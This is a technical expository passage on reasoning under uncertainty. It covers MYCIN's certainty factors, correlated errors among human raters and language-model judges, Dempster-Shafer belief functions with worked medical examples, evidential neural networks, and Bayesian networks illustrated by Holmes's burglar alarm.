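The third example comes from a March 1976 memo by William Clancey, the student in the MYCIN group who had argued with Victor Yu about small CFs. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints the memo, which describes a program for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20 percent chance of rain supports "it will rain today" with a CF of 0.1, and so do heavy clouds. Summer counts against rain with a CF of -0.9. Each rule seemed right to Clancey alone. When all three applied, MYCIN's formula gave -0.71, but Clancey's own judgment was 0.5. With only the forecast and the season, the formula gave -0.8 and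 Clancey preferred 0.21. Clouds and a 20 percent forecast are ordinary in winter but unusual in summer, so in summer they are much stronger evidence of rain. Van Melle's later formula would have done slightly worse, giving -0.88 for all three rules.

Here, the strength of one piece of evidence depends on another, even though they share no source and no rival cause explains either away. Clancey admitted he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". Under the memo's test, if rules B and C have the same CF but an expert would give "A and B" a different CF from "A and C", the rules are not modular and the expert should write the combinations as separate rules.

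### Many weak signs

Ten rules with a CF of 0.2, each too weak to pass MYCIN's cutoff, combine to a CF of 0.89. On Heckerman's scale, a CF of 0.2 is a likelihood ratio of 1.25, and ten independent findings of that strength multiply to about 9.3. It is reasonable to let such evidence accumulate, but the result does not make the conclusion 89 percent probable. If the hypothesis had a prior probability of 1 percent, the ten findings would raise it to about 9 percent.

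The more serious problem is that the ten rules may not be ten pieces of evidence. If they all restate one observation, the right total is 0.2. If they partly overlap, the right total is between 0.2 and the total for independent evidence, but the CFs contain no information about where. A damping factor like the one the MYCIN team considered would lower the total in every case, even when the findings are separate. The program needs information about where each piece of evidence came from.

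### How much harm it did

The MYCIN group knew most of this early on. Shortliffe had already insisted in his thesis that rule authors put dependent evidence into a single rule, and that someone screen each new rule for bad interactions with the old ones. Clancey conceded in a memo that these warnings were "simply overlooked or undervalued". Shortliffe also made several of Adams's points in a memo of January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared. The group kept the model anyway because it needed only one number per rule and MYCIN's results were good. Adams accepted that MYCIN had succeeded despite the theoretical objections, probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, but added that the model could not do as well in many other fields.

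This is a good defence of MYCIN but a weak one of certainty factors in general. According to Heckerman, certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, and MYCIN's good results are little evidence of how well they worked in other systems.

*Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (2013, reposted) describes an experiment in which participants built small systems to predict a malfunction from temperature and pressure. Systems built with EMYCIN's certainty factors overestimated the chance of a malfunction when the evidence was mixed. For normal temperature with high pressure, they gave an average estimate of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while four other methods gave between 0.33 and 0.50. PROSPECTOR's method, which used likelihood ratios, did about as badly at 0.80. The people who built these systems had been no more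 inclined than other participants to predict malfunctions from mixed evidence. The paper attributes the error to the numbers they supplied, so the result is better evidence that people struggle to state the strength of evidence one rule at a time than that MYCIN's formulas were at fault.

Bayesian networks also use the parallel-combination formula, under the name "noisy-OR". Suppose a burglar sets off the alarm with probability X, an earthquake does so with probability Y, and the two act independently. If both happen, the alarm rings with probability X + Y × (1 - X). This is MYCIN's formula applied from causes to their effect, where it is often reasonable to assume that each cause acts independently. Heckerman and Horvitz acknowledge that rules can represent some kinds of dependence efficiently, but say the conditions for this are rarely met in practice.

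### Raters and AI judges

Double counting can also happen with judgments about values. Suppose ten raters compare two answers to a question about caring for an elderly parent, and each picks the better answer 60 percent of the time. Each vote then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If all ten choose the same answer and they judged independently, the ratios multiply to about 58, and someone who started out undecided should now be 98 percent sure. But if their instructions told them to prefer whichever answer recommends seeing a professional, the ten votes share a single source, like the ten news reports from one telephone interview, and together they provide only as much evidence as the instruction does.

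How votes should be counted depends on the question they are meant to answer. A survey of what people want should count everyone, including people who all got their opinion from the same newspaper, because each person's preference is part of what is being measured. When raters judge which answer is *right*, their votes are evidence, and votes that rely on the same source should not count separately. If raters set aside their own views to follow instructions, their votes are not good evidence of what people want either, since they reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the instructions.

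Developers now often use language models as judges in place of human raters, and hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by taking multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they picked the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.7 percent if models chose their wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on a second set of 14,042 questions, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and independent judges would tend to pick them too.

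More accurate models overlapped more in their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may partly be because the questions that good models still get wrong have the most tempting wrong answers. The overlap is a problem when one model grades another, because the grader will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves for this reason.

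Their third test was closer to a value judgment. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own on 450 pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd human rating would make both models look wrong in the same direction.

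How many independent opinions does such a panel contain? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

Nine models from seven developers classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On a task where the models chose the better of two responses, the nine were equivalent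 to 2.0 votes.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If they had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Human raters are not independent either, but Kohli estimates that ten of them are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this kind of task.

Similar results appear in law and forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent and the best single model on 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

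Choosing judges from different developers reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. Kohli's three most closely correlated pairs all came from different developers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, using signals inside each model to infer whether it accepted a claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This can happen because shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. If one judge accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, both will accept 0.5 percent if their errors are independent, and 5 percent if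 their errors overlap as much as possible. Replacing a judge with a less similar but less accurate one may therefore not reduce shared mistakes.

All these studies had an answer key, or at least a human majority to stand in for one. A disputed moral question has no answer key, so we can see that the judges agree but can't measure how far their errors overlap. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no key. They give a model both a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both, they must share a mistake. One could do the same with "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better". But the check only catches shared mistakes when both models contradict themselves. In the study it caught 5 to 78 percent of them, depending on the method used to read the models' verdicts.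 In the rest, at least one of the two models had accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one.

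## Dempster-Shafer theory and the representation of ignorance

MYCIN's certainty factors (CFs) grew out of an expert's refusal to count the 0.3 left over from 0.7 support for streptococcus as evidence against it. They only partly met this objection, because a CF of 0 can mean either that the program has no evidence about an organism or that it has strong evidence for and against it that cancels out. Dempster-Shafer theory gives a separate number to the belief that the evidence leaves undecided. The distinction between missing and conflicting evidence also applies to what people want, since a patient whom nobody has asked about a treatment is in a different position from one who is torn over it.

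The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics of Dempster-Shafer theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer rebuilt it as a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Hardly anyone else took it up until August 1981, when, as Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, three papers from Californian laboratories recommended it at an AI conference in Vancouver. All three groups had learned of the book from John Lowrance, a doctoral student who had given a job talk at the laboratories the year before. One of the papers, by Jeff Barnett, gave the theory its present name, and another, by Leonard Friedman, suggested using it in systems such as MYCIN. Zadeh (1986) wrote in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that the theory had "attracted considerable attention" in AI, though people found it hard to master.

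### Belief in a group of diseases

Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe explained the theory to builders of expert systems in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book. Their example is a patient with jaundice caused by blocked bile flow. To keep the example small, they assume that exactly one of four causes is present: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. The first two are problems inside the liver, and the other two are outside it.

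Suppose a finding supports "inside the liver" to degree 0.6 but gives no reason to prefer hepatitis to cirrhosis. With a probability distribution, the physician has to divide the 0.6 between those two diseases and give the remaining 0.4 to the other two. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the physician assign *mass* to any group of diseases, as long as the masses add up to 1. Here the group {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets 0.6 and the whole list of four gets 0.4, which stays uncommitted. With no evidence, the whole list gets a mass of 1.

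Two further quantities follow from the masses for any group A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) for every group B that lies entirely within A

Pl(A) = 1 - Bel(not A)

The belief function Bel(A) measures how far the evidence supports A, and the plausibility Pl(A) measures how far it leaves A open. After the first finding, "hepatitis or cirrhosis" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. Hepatitis alone has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, because nothing yet favours it or counts against it.

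Dempster's rule combines two independent pieces of evidence. It multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and gives the product to whatever the two groups have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product is conflict. The rule discards it and rescales the rest:

m(A) = (the sum of m1(B) × m2(C) for all B and C whose overlap is exactly A) / (1 - K)

K is the total of the discarded products. Suppose a second finding counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7. This gives a mass of 0.7 to the other three diseases together and 0.3 to the whole list. The overlap of {hepatitis, cirrhosis} with {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} is cirrhosis, so cirrhosis gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, although neither finding supports cirrhosis specifically. The other products are 0.18 for {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, 0.28 for the three diseases other than hepatitis, and 0.12 for the whole list. The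 findings do not conflict, so K is 0.

A third finding supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. This conflicts with the mass of 0.42 on cirrhosis and 0.28 on the group without hepatitis, so the conflict K is 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. The rule discards more than half the mass and divides the rest by 0.44. The table gives the range from belief to plausibility at each stage.

| Diagnosis | After the first finding | After two | After three |
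|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| Cirrhosis | 0 to 1 | 0.42 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.45 |
| Gallstones | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.82 to 1 |

### MYCIN's rules and the cost of groups

Gordon and Shortliffe argued that MYCIN could adopt the theory without changing the numbers in its rules. A rule that supports an organism with a CF of 0.7 would assign a mass of 0.7 to that organism and 0.3 to the whole list of organisms. Dempster's rule and MYCIN's parallel combination both give 0.82 when two rules support the same organism at 0.4 and 0.7.

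The methods give different results when the evidence conflicts. If one rule supports an organism at 0.8 and another opposes it at 0.8, MYCIN's formula returns 0, as though neither rule had applied. Dempster's rule assigns a belief of 0.44 to the organism's presence and 0.44 to its absence, and leaves 0.11 uncommitted. Under Dempster's rule, evidence about one organism also changes the belief in its rivals, which does not happen in MYCIN. In an example with eight rules and three organisms, the rules about streptococcus support it to degree 0.58 by themselves, and evidence against the other two organisms raises this to 0.70.

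The team never reported running this version in MYCIN, and wrote in the chapter that they had "not yet implemented the model". They also explained why this version would have missed much of the benefit. MYCIN's rules mostly concerned single organisms, so a rule for evidence that favoured the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of gut bacteria, had to list individual species with different CFs, which were "based more on guesswork than on solid data". Physicians often choose drugs at the level of the family anyway. Assigning mass to the whole family would have represented the evidence more accurately, but assigning mass to groups requires much more computation.

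A set of n possibilities has 2^n subsets. Four diseases have 15 non-empty subsets, while MYCIN's roughly 120 organisms have more than 10^36. If a patient can have several diseases at once, each combination of diseases counts as one possibility, so the number is far larger still. Barnett found a way to combine the evidence in time proportional to the number of hypotheses, but it works only if every rule supports or opposes a single hypothesis. Gordon and Shortliffe expected computing time to grow exponentially once MYCIN reasoned about families as well as species.

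That fear proved too pessimistic for groups that form a tree, as families and species do. In 1985 Gordon and Shortliffe published an approximate method for trees. Shafer saw from a preprint that the approximation was unnecessary, and he and a student, Roger Logan, published an exact method in 1987. With Prakash Shenoy he then generalised it into *local computation*. The program arranges the questions in a network, combines evidence within small clusters of related questions, and passes only summaries between clusters. This works well when each question bears directly on only a few others, but the computation within a cluster still grows exponentially with the cluster's size.

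Sampling is another shortcut. The program draws one group at random from each piece of evidence, with probabilities given by its masses, and checks what the groups have in common. If they have nothing in common, it discards the trial. The fraction of the remaining trials in which the overlap falls within A estimates Bel(A). In the jaundice example, 44 percent of trials would be usable. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), warns that conflict tends to build up as evidence accumulates, until only a tiny fraction of trials survive. Sampling therefore often fails on large problems, where people most need a shortcut.

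### Two doctors and a tumour

Discarding the conflict can also produce strange answers. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave the best-known example. Two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, even though both doctors consider it very unlikely, because it is the only diagnosis they both allow.

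The product for meningitis with concussion is 0.9801, and the products for meningitis with tumour and tumour with concussion are 0.0099 each. These three pairs are contradictory, so K is the sum of their products, 0.9999. The only consistent pair is tumour with tumour, which has a product of 0.0001, and dividing this by 1 - K gives 1.

Bayes' theorem would give the same answer if each doctor's figures were treated as likelihoods from independent sources, so this result is less peculiar to Dempster-Shafer theory than it looks. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it exactly 0, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only a tumour remains. The mistake was to accept the zeros, since no real doctor's judgment deserves that much trust. A program that asks experts for numbers will often receive zeros they did not mean literally.

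Shafer's theory has a standard repair, called discounting. If we trust a source only to degree 0.9, we multiply its masses by 0.9 and leave the other 0.1 uncommitted. The first doctor now gives meningitis 0.891, a tumour 0.009 and the whole list 0.1, and the second doctor's figures change in the same way. The conflict falls to about 0.81, and the calculation becomes:

| Result | Product before rescaling | Mass after rescaling |
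|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891 | 0.47 |
| Concussion | 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891 | 0.47 |
| Tumour | 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019 | 0.01 |
| Uncommitted | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.05 |

Most people would accept this result, and it does not depend much on the choice of 10 percent. A discount of only 1 percent gives 0.49, 0.49 and 0.015. The tumour becomes a serious possibility again only if we consider the doctors almost infallible, with a discount of around 0.01 percent.

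The repair still rests on assumptions that need justification. It assumes that a doctor's opinion is either reliable or carries no information, and that the two doctors fail independently, which would be wrong if both had read the same mislabelled scan. The final figures also do not show that the doctors contradicted each other. A reader who sees 0.47 for both meningitis and concussion might think that both doctors were undecided between the two, when each was nearly sure of a different diagnosis.

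Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who trained as a physician, preferred to keep the conflict visible. His version, the Transferable Belief Model, usually combines evidence using Dempster's rule without the final division, which Pichon and Denœux (2010) call the unnormalised rule in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*. In Zadeh's original case, this rule assigns 0.9999 to conflict and 0.0001 to a tumour. With the 10 percent discount, it assigns 0.81 to conflict and about 0.09 each to meningitis and concussion.

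A large conflict means that at least one doctor is wrong or that the true disease is missing from the list, but the user can't tell which from the conflict alone. Shafer's alternative is to add an entry, such as "some other disease", that none of the evidence counts against. No overlap is then ever empty, so there is nothing to rescale. This handles an incomplete list, but whoever sets up the problem has to think of adding the entry beforehand.

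Other researchers replaced the rule itself. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, a later critique, recommends a method called PCR5, which divides each piece of conflicting mass among the hypotheses that produced it, in proportion to their masses. In Zadeh's case, this gives meningitis and concussion almost 0.5 each and a tumour 0.0003. A more cautious rule assumes only that at least one doctor is right. It puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", but new evidence can never narrow the list of possible diagnoses. Each replacement makes a different assumption about how sources go wrong, and we can't tell which assumption is true from the two doctors' numbers alone.

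### What a belief function measures

Judea Pearl, who did much to develop Bayesian networks, had a more basic objection. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he argues that Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence *proves* A, which is rarely what we want to know. In the jaundice example, hepatitis has a belief of 0 after the first finding because that finding could never prove hepatitis, however reliable it was. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence leaves no other explanation. Replacing parts based on the second probability could be wasteful.

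Bel, the chance that a claim can be proved, is the right answer to some questions. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Pearl (1999) describes a school drawing up its timetable. One teacher has an 80 percent chance of being unable to work on Mondays and Thursdays. A colleague who hates teaching on Tuesday evenings asks how likely it is that nobody else will be able to take that class. The colleague intends to refuse if there is any alternative, so only the chance of being forced to teach it matters, which is what Bel measures.

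Pearl's second complaint is that the theory often can't use the numbers we have, even though its main attraction is that it doesn't require the ones we lack. Suppose we know that half of all patients have symptom 1 and half have symptom 2, but not how often the two occur together. Any one of the four combinations might never occur, so each should have a belief of 0. But "symptom 1", "no symptom 1", "symptom 2" and "no symptom 2" should each have a belief of 0.5. Since the single combinations have no mass, each of these four would need its own mass of 0.5. That adds up to 2, but masses must add up to 1, so no belief function can represent this ordinary state of knowledge.

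Dempster-Shafer theory also has trouble with if-then rules that have exceptions, which make up most of an expert system. Suppose hepatitis leads to some complication with a strength of 0.9 and cirrhosis does so with a strength of 0.7. If a patient certainly has one of the two, but we don't know which, the risk should be between 0.7 and 0.9. The usual encoding turns each rule into a mass on the statement "either the patient does not have this disease, or the complication occurs". We can then prove the complication only if both rules hold, so the belief is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Adding medical detail by dividing one of the diseases into subtypes, each with its own rule, lowers the belief further, even if every subtype tends to cause the complication.

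Pearl thought the theory was most useful for recording single pieces of evidence, which a program could then convert to likelihood ratios. Support of degree p for a claim corresponds to a ratio of 1 / (1 - p), so the first jaundice finding, which supports a problem inside the liver to degree 0.6, has a ratio of 2.5. David Heckerman derived the same scale for positive certainty factors. With a prior probability of 0.25 for each disease, both Dempster's rule and Bayes' theorem raise "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to 0.71. Once every possibility has a prior, the extra structure of a belief function does not change the final answer.

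### The prisoner and the guard

Pearl and Shafer disagreed most sharply over an old puzzle about three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl. One will be executed and the other two released, and each has a one-third chance of being executed. The guard knows who will be executed but may not tell Art his own fate. Art persuades the guard to name one of the other two who will be released, and the guard names Carl.

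In Pearl's analysis, Art's belief that he will die rises from 1/3 to 1/2 under Dempster's rule, and it would have risen by the same amount if the guard had named Bob. A prisoner who would wait at a risk of 1/3 but try to escape at 1/2 would therefore try to escape whatever the guard said, so he might as well do it before asking. Pearl concludes that people who act on such beliefs can be led to pay for useless information.

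Art's true risk depends on what the guard does when both Bob and Carl are due for release. If the guard chooses between them at random, the risk is still 1/3. If the guard always names Carl when possible, it is 1/2, and if the guard always names Bob when possible, it is 0. Since we don't know the guard's habits, we can only say that the risk is between 0 and 1/2. But the belief and the plausibility are both exactly 1/2, so the gap between them, which was supposed to show our ignorance, is zero.

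Shafer replies that a careless Bayesian makes the same mistake. If Art conditions on "Carl will be released", his probability of dying also rises to 1/2. He should instead condition on the guard *saying* so, which requires a probability for how the guard chooses. If he has no evidence about this, he has no good Bayesian argument either. More generally, conditioning on information is only safe if we got it in an unbiased way, and someone has to judge whether we did. Critics complained that Dempster's rule relies on an intuitive judgment that two pieces of evidence are independent. Shafer answers that Bayesians need the same kind of judgment before they can use their own rule.

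This is a good reply to the claim that probability needs no such judgments, but it leaves Pearl with an advantage. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl imagines that Art asks 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, and all of them name Carl. If Art were the victim, some of them would surely have named Bob. That none did strongly suggests that Bob is the victim. A Bayesian can write down an assumption about the guards, vary it and see how the answer changes. The simple belief-function analysis uses only the fact that Carl will be released, so its answer is still 1/2 after 1,000 guards.

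Shafer accepts that Dempster's rule should not be used here, because the guard always avoids naming Art. He distinguishes links between evidence and conclusion that hold only on one occasion, such as what a particular witness happened to say, from permanent links, which are the same every time, as when someone picks the victim by lot. He considers the rule unsafe when more than one piece of evidence depends on a permanent link, and says that even one such piece makes independence harder to secure. Pearl found this distinction hard to define and to test in practice, and asked for a precise criterion that would exclude the prisoners example without excluding most useful applications.

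### A witness and a coded message

Shafer also rejects the question that Pearl wants answered. In his main example, Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. In his experience, witnesses like her are reliable 90 percent of the time. If she is reliable, the tree fell. If she isn't, her statement is not evidence either way. He therefore has a belief of 0.9 that the tree fell and 0 that it didn't.

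Pearl would ask for the probability that a tree fell. Shafer says there may be no such number, because he has a record of how often people like Betty are right, but no relevant record of how often trees fall on his car on days like this one. He thinks we construct probabilities by comparing our evidence with a standard case, such as a game of chance with known odds. For some evidence, he thinks an unreliable witness is a better comparison, and then a belief function describes the evidence better than a probability would.

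He generalises the witness example to a coded message. A sender picks a code at random, with known probabilities, and encodes a true statement. We see the message but don't know which code was used. We decode the message with each possible code, and our belief in a claim is the total probability of the codes for which the decoded message implies that claim.

In *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013), a reposted paper from the 1980s, Kathryn Laskey finds a difficulty in the example of a spy who tries to learn whether the enemy will attack at dawn and then reports BANANA. The spy is using one of two codes. Under the first, which has a probability of 1/3, the word means "I could not find out". Under the second, which has a probability of 2/3, it means "no attack". The belief in "no attack" is therefore 2/3.

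Suppose the first code is changed so that BANANA can mean either "no attack" or "I could not find out". The belief stays at 2/3, because BANANA still proves nothing under that code. But a spy who learned that there would be no attack would now send BANANA under both codes, so the word is stronger evidence that she learned this. Its likelihood ratio for "no attack" over "could not find out" rises from 2 to 3.

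The belief function leaves out the ratios of 2 and 3, which come entirely from the known probabilities of the codes. Shafer's usual defence is that we should not invent probabilities we have no evidence for. That is a reason not to guess beforehand what the spy was likely to learn, but it does not justify leaving out the ratios.

Shafer saw belief functions and Bayesian probability as two languages for weighing evidence, each of which might or might not produce a persuasive argument in a particular case. He once used both to work out which of two rooms was the original part of his Kansas farmhouse, using clues from the ceiling, the crawl space and neighbours. This attitude suits one-off questions, where a person can look at both arguments and decide which fits better. An expert system has to apply its method to thousands of cases without anyone checking the fit, so its designers need to know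 in advance when the method is safe. Pearl was asking for an account of when belief functions are safe to use, which the theory's defenders had not supplied.

### Uncommitted belief in neural networks

Interest in the theory revived when researchers wanted neural networks to signal that they did not know an answer. An ordinary image classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its classes even when the picture shows something unlike anything in its training data. Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir introduced an alternative called evidential deep learning in 2018. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which can be any number from 0 upwards. With K classes and a total of E units of evidence:

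belief in a class = its evidence / (E + K)

uncommitted mass = K / (E + K)

With three classes and 12 units of evidence, all for "cat", the belief in "cat" is 12/15, or 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is uncommitted. With no evidence, all the mass is uncommitted. The network puts mass only on single classes and on the full list, so it can't represent the jaundice finding, which supported a pair of diseases but neither one in particular.

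Despite its name, the "evidence" these networks output need not grow as they see more examples. One common training method minimises the average error on the examples plus w times a penalty for outputting evidence, where the designer chooses w. Suppose many examples look the same to the network, but some are labelled "cat" and others "dog". The best possible output for them under this method has a total evidence of 1/w. If w is 0.1, the network should output 10 units of evidence whether it has seen ten examples or ten million. With three classes, 3/13 of the mass, or 0.23, stays uncommitted however much data there is. This figure depends on w and does not measure how much the network has learned.

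Maohao Shen and colleagues analysed a wide class of these methods in 2024 and found that they generally behave this way. The methods can still be good at flagging unfamiliar images, but the researchers concluded that they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly, and that the networks are better understood as detectors of unusual inputs. A user could reasonably let such a network pass odd cases to a person, but should not read an uncommitted mass of 0.2 as a measured degree of ignorance.

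Another approach restores the groups of answers. Denœux (2020) notes that a belief function is mathematically equivalent to a random set, which we can picture as a group of answers drawn at random, with each group's mass as its chance of being drawn. In 2025 Muhammad Mubashar, Shireen Manchingal and Fabio Cuzzolin built language models on this idea. A standard language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their models also give belief to sets of tokens, and the spread of probabilities that these beliefs allow is meant to show how unsure the model is.

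A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2^32,000 subsets, so the researchers faced Gordon and Shortliffe's problem on a much larger scale. Their solution, which resembles the earlier ones, is to group similar tokens into a hierarchy and keep only a limited number of sets from it. On two question-answering tests, their versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-2 gave more correct answers than the standard versions did, and the measure of uncertainty showed some promise for detecting invented answers.

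These models are small by current standards. The masses also concern the next token, whereas a user wants to know whether the whole answer is true. A model may be uncertain whether the next word is "large" or "big" without being uncertain about the fact it is stating. It may also complete a false sentence with no uncertainty about the next token, because the same mistake was common in its training data.

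## Bayesian networks and why probability prevailed

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and conditional probabilities that shows which variables depend directly on which. A program can use it to work out an enormous table of probabilities from a small part of the table, which MYCIN's builders had no way to do. The idea had several inventors, and Heckerman traces it to a 1921 paper by Sewall Wright. Judea Pearl and others made it a practical tool for AI in the 1980s.

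### Holmes's alarm as a network

Heckerman's network for Mr. Holmes has six variables, each drawn as a node. Arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from earthquake to radio newscast, and from alarm to each neighbour's call. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values.

| Event | Probability |
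|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | 0.0003 |
| Alarm rings | 0.96 with both a burglary and an earthquake, 0.95 with only a burglary, 0.2 with only an earthquake, 0.01 with neither |
| Newscast reports an earthquake | 0.9 if there was one, 0.0002 if not |
| Watson calls | 0.8 if the alarm is ringing, 0.4 if not |
| Gibbons calls | 0.4 if the alarm is ringing, 0.04 if not |

The missing arrows also carry information. There is no arrow from burglary to Watson's call, which means that once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, learning about a burglary would not change the chance that Watson calls. With independence statements like this one, the probability of any complete combination of events is a product of entries from the tables. Using the first letter of each variable, with n for the newscast:

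P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) × P(b) × P(a|e, b) × P(n|e) × P(w|a) × P(g|a)

Suppose both neighbours call. If the alarm is ringing, the probability of both calls is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and if it is silent, the probability is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. We can multiply because the calls are conditionally independent given the alarm. A burglary sets off the alarm 95 percent of the time, so the probability of both calls given a burglary is 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016, or 0.305. Without a burglary, the alarm rings about 1 percent of the time, and the probability of both calls is 0.019. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16, which raises the probability of a burglary from 0.0001 to 0.0016.

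Now the newscast reports an earthquake. Such a report is 4,500 times as likely after an earthquake as without one, so by itself it raises the probability of an earthquake from 0.0003 to 0.57. This raises the chance that the alarm would ring without a burglar from 0.01 to 0.12, and the chance of both calls without a burglar from 0.019 to 0.052. The chance of both calls with a burglar hardly changes, so the likelihood ratio falls to 5.9 and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.0006.

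| What Holmes has learned | Alarm is ringing | Earthquake | Burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Newscast only | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.0001 |
| Both calls | 0.17 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.0006 |

The graph has no arrow between burglary and earthquake and no common cause of the two, so the newscast alone leaves the probability of a burglary unchanged. But both have arrows into the alarm. Once Holmes has some evidence that the alarm rang, evidence for one lowers the probability of the other, because either could explain the alarm. Holmes did not have to write a rule about how earthquakes affect the probability of a burglary.

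From the calls alone, MYCIN's functions gave "burglary" a certainty factor (CF) of 0.94. On Heckerman's scale, that is a likelihood ratio of about 17, close to the network's 16. With the newscast added, the functions gave a CF of 0.99, or a ratio of about 80, while the network gave a ratio of 5.9.

### Fewer numbers, from cause to effect

A full table for six yes-no variables needs 63 numbers, and Holmes's network needs 12. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. The earlier example of ten diseases and twenty findings had more than a billion combinations. If the diseases are independent and each finding depends directly on at most three of them, a network needs at most 10 + 20 × 8 = 170 numbers.

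A finding with many causes still needs a large table, with 1,024 rows for ten causes. Builders often use the noisy-OR formula instead, which needs one number per cause and one "leak", the chance that the effect occurs without any of the listed causes. Ten causes then need 11 numbers. Holmes's alarm fits the formula. With a leak of 0.01, 0.95 for a burglary and 0.2 for an earthquake, it gives 0.96 for both together. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013), a reposted paper from the 1980s, recommends generalised versions of noisy-OR to reduce the number of judgments an expert has to make.

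The CF model required rules that run from evidence to hypothesis, such as "if alarm then burglary". Heckerman cites psychological research showing that people are usually more comfortable judging how likely an effect is given its cause. Probabilities in this direction are also easier to maintain. How often a disease produces a fever is fairly stable, but how often a fever indicates that disease depends on which other illnesses are going around. If burglaries became ten times as common, Holmes would have to change one number in his network, whereas in a rule-based system he would have to reconsider every rule that concludes burglary.

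Experts also find it easier to say which variables are independent than to estimate probabilities, so they can draw the graph first and add the numbers later. An expert who prefers to reason from effect to cause can reverse an arrow, though this may require adding other arrows.

### Getting an answer out of the graph

Adding up every combination of events works for six variables but not for a hundred. Pearl's method instead passes messages between neighbouring nodes. In Holmes's network, the calls pass the alarm node a likelihood ratio of 20, and the earthquake node passes it a probability of 0.57. The alarm node combines these and passes the burglary node the ratio of 5.9. Each message leaves out whatever the receiving node sent, so evidence cannot return to its source and be counted again.

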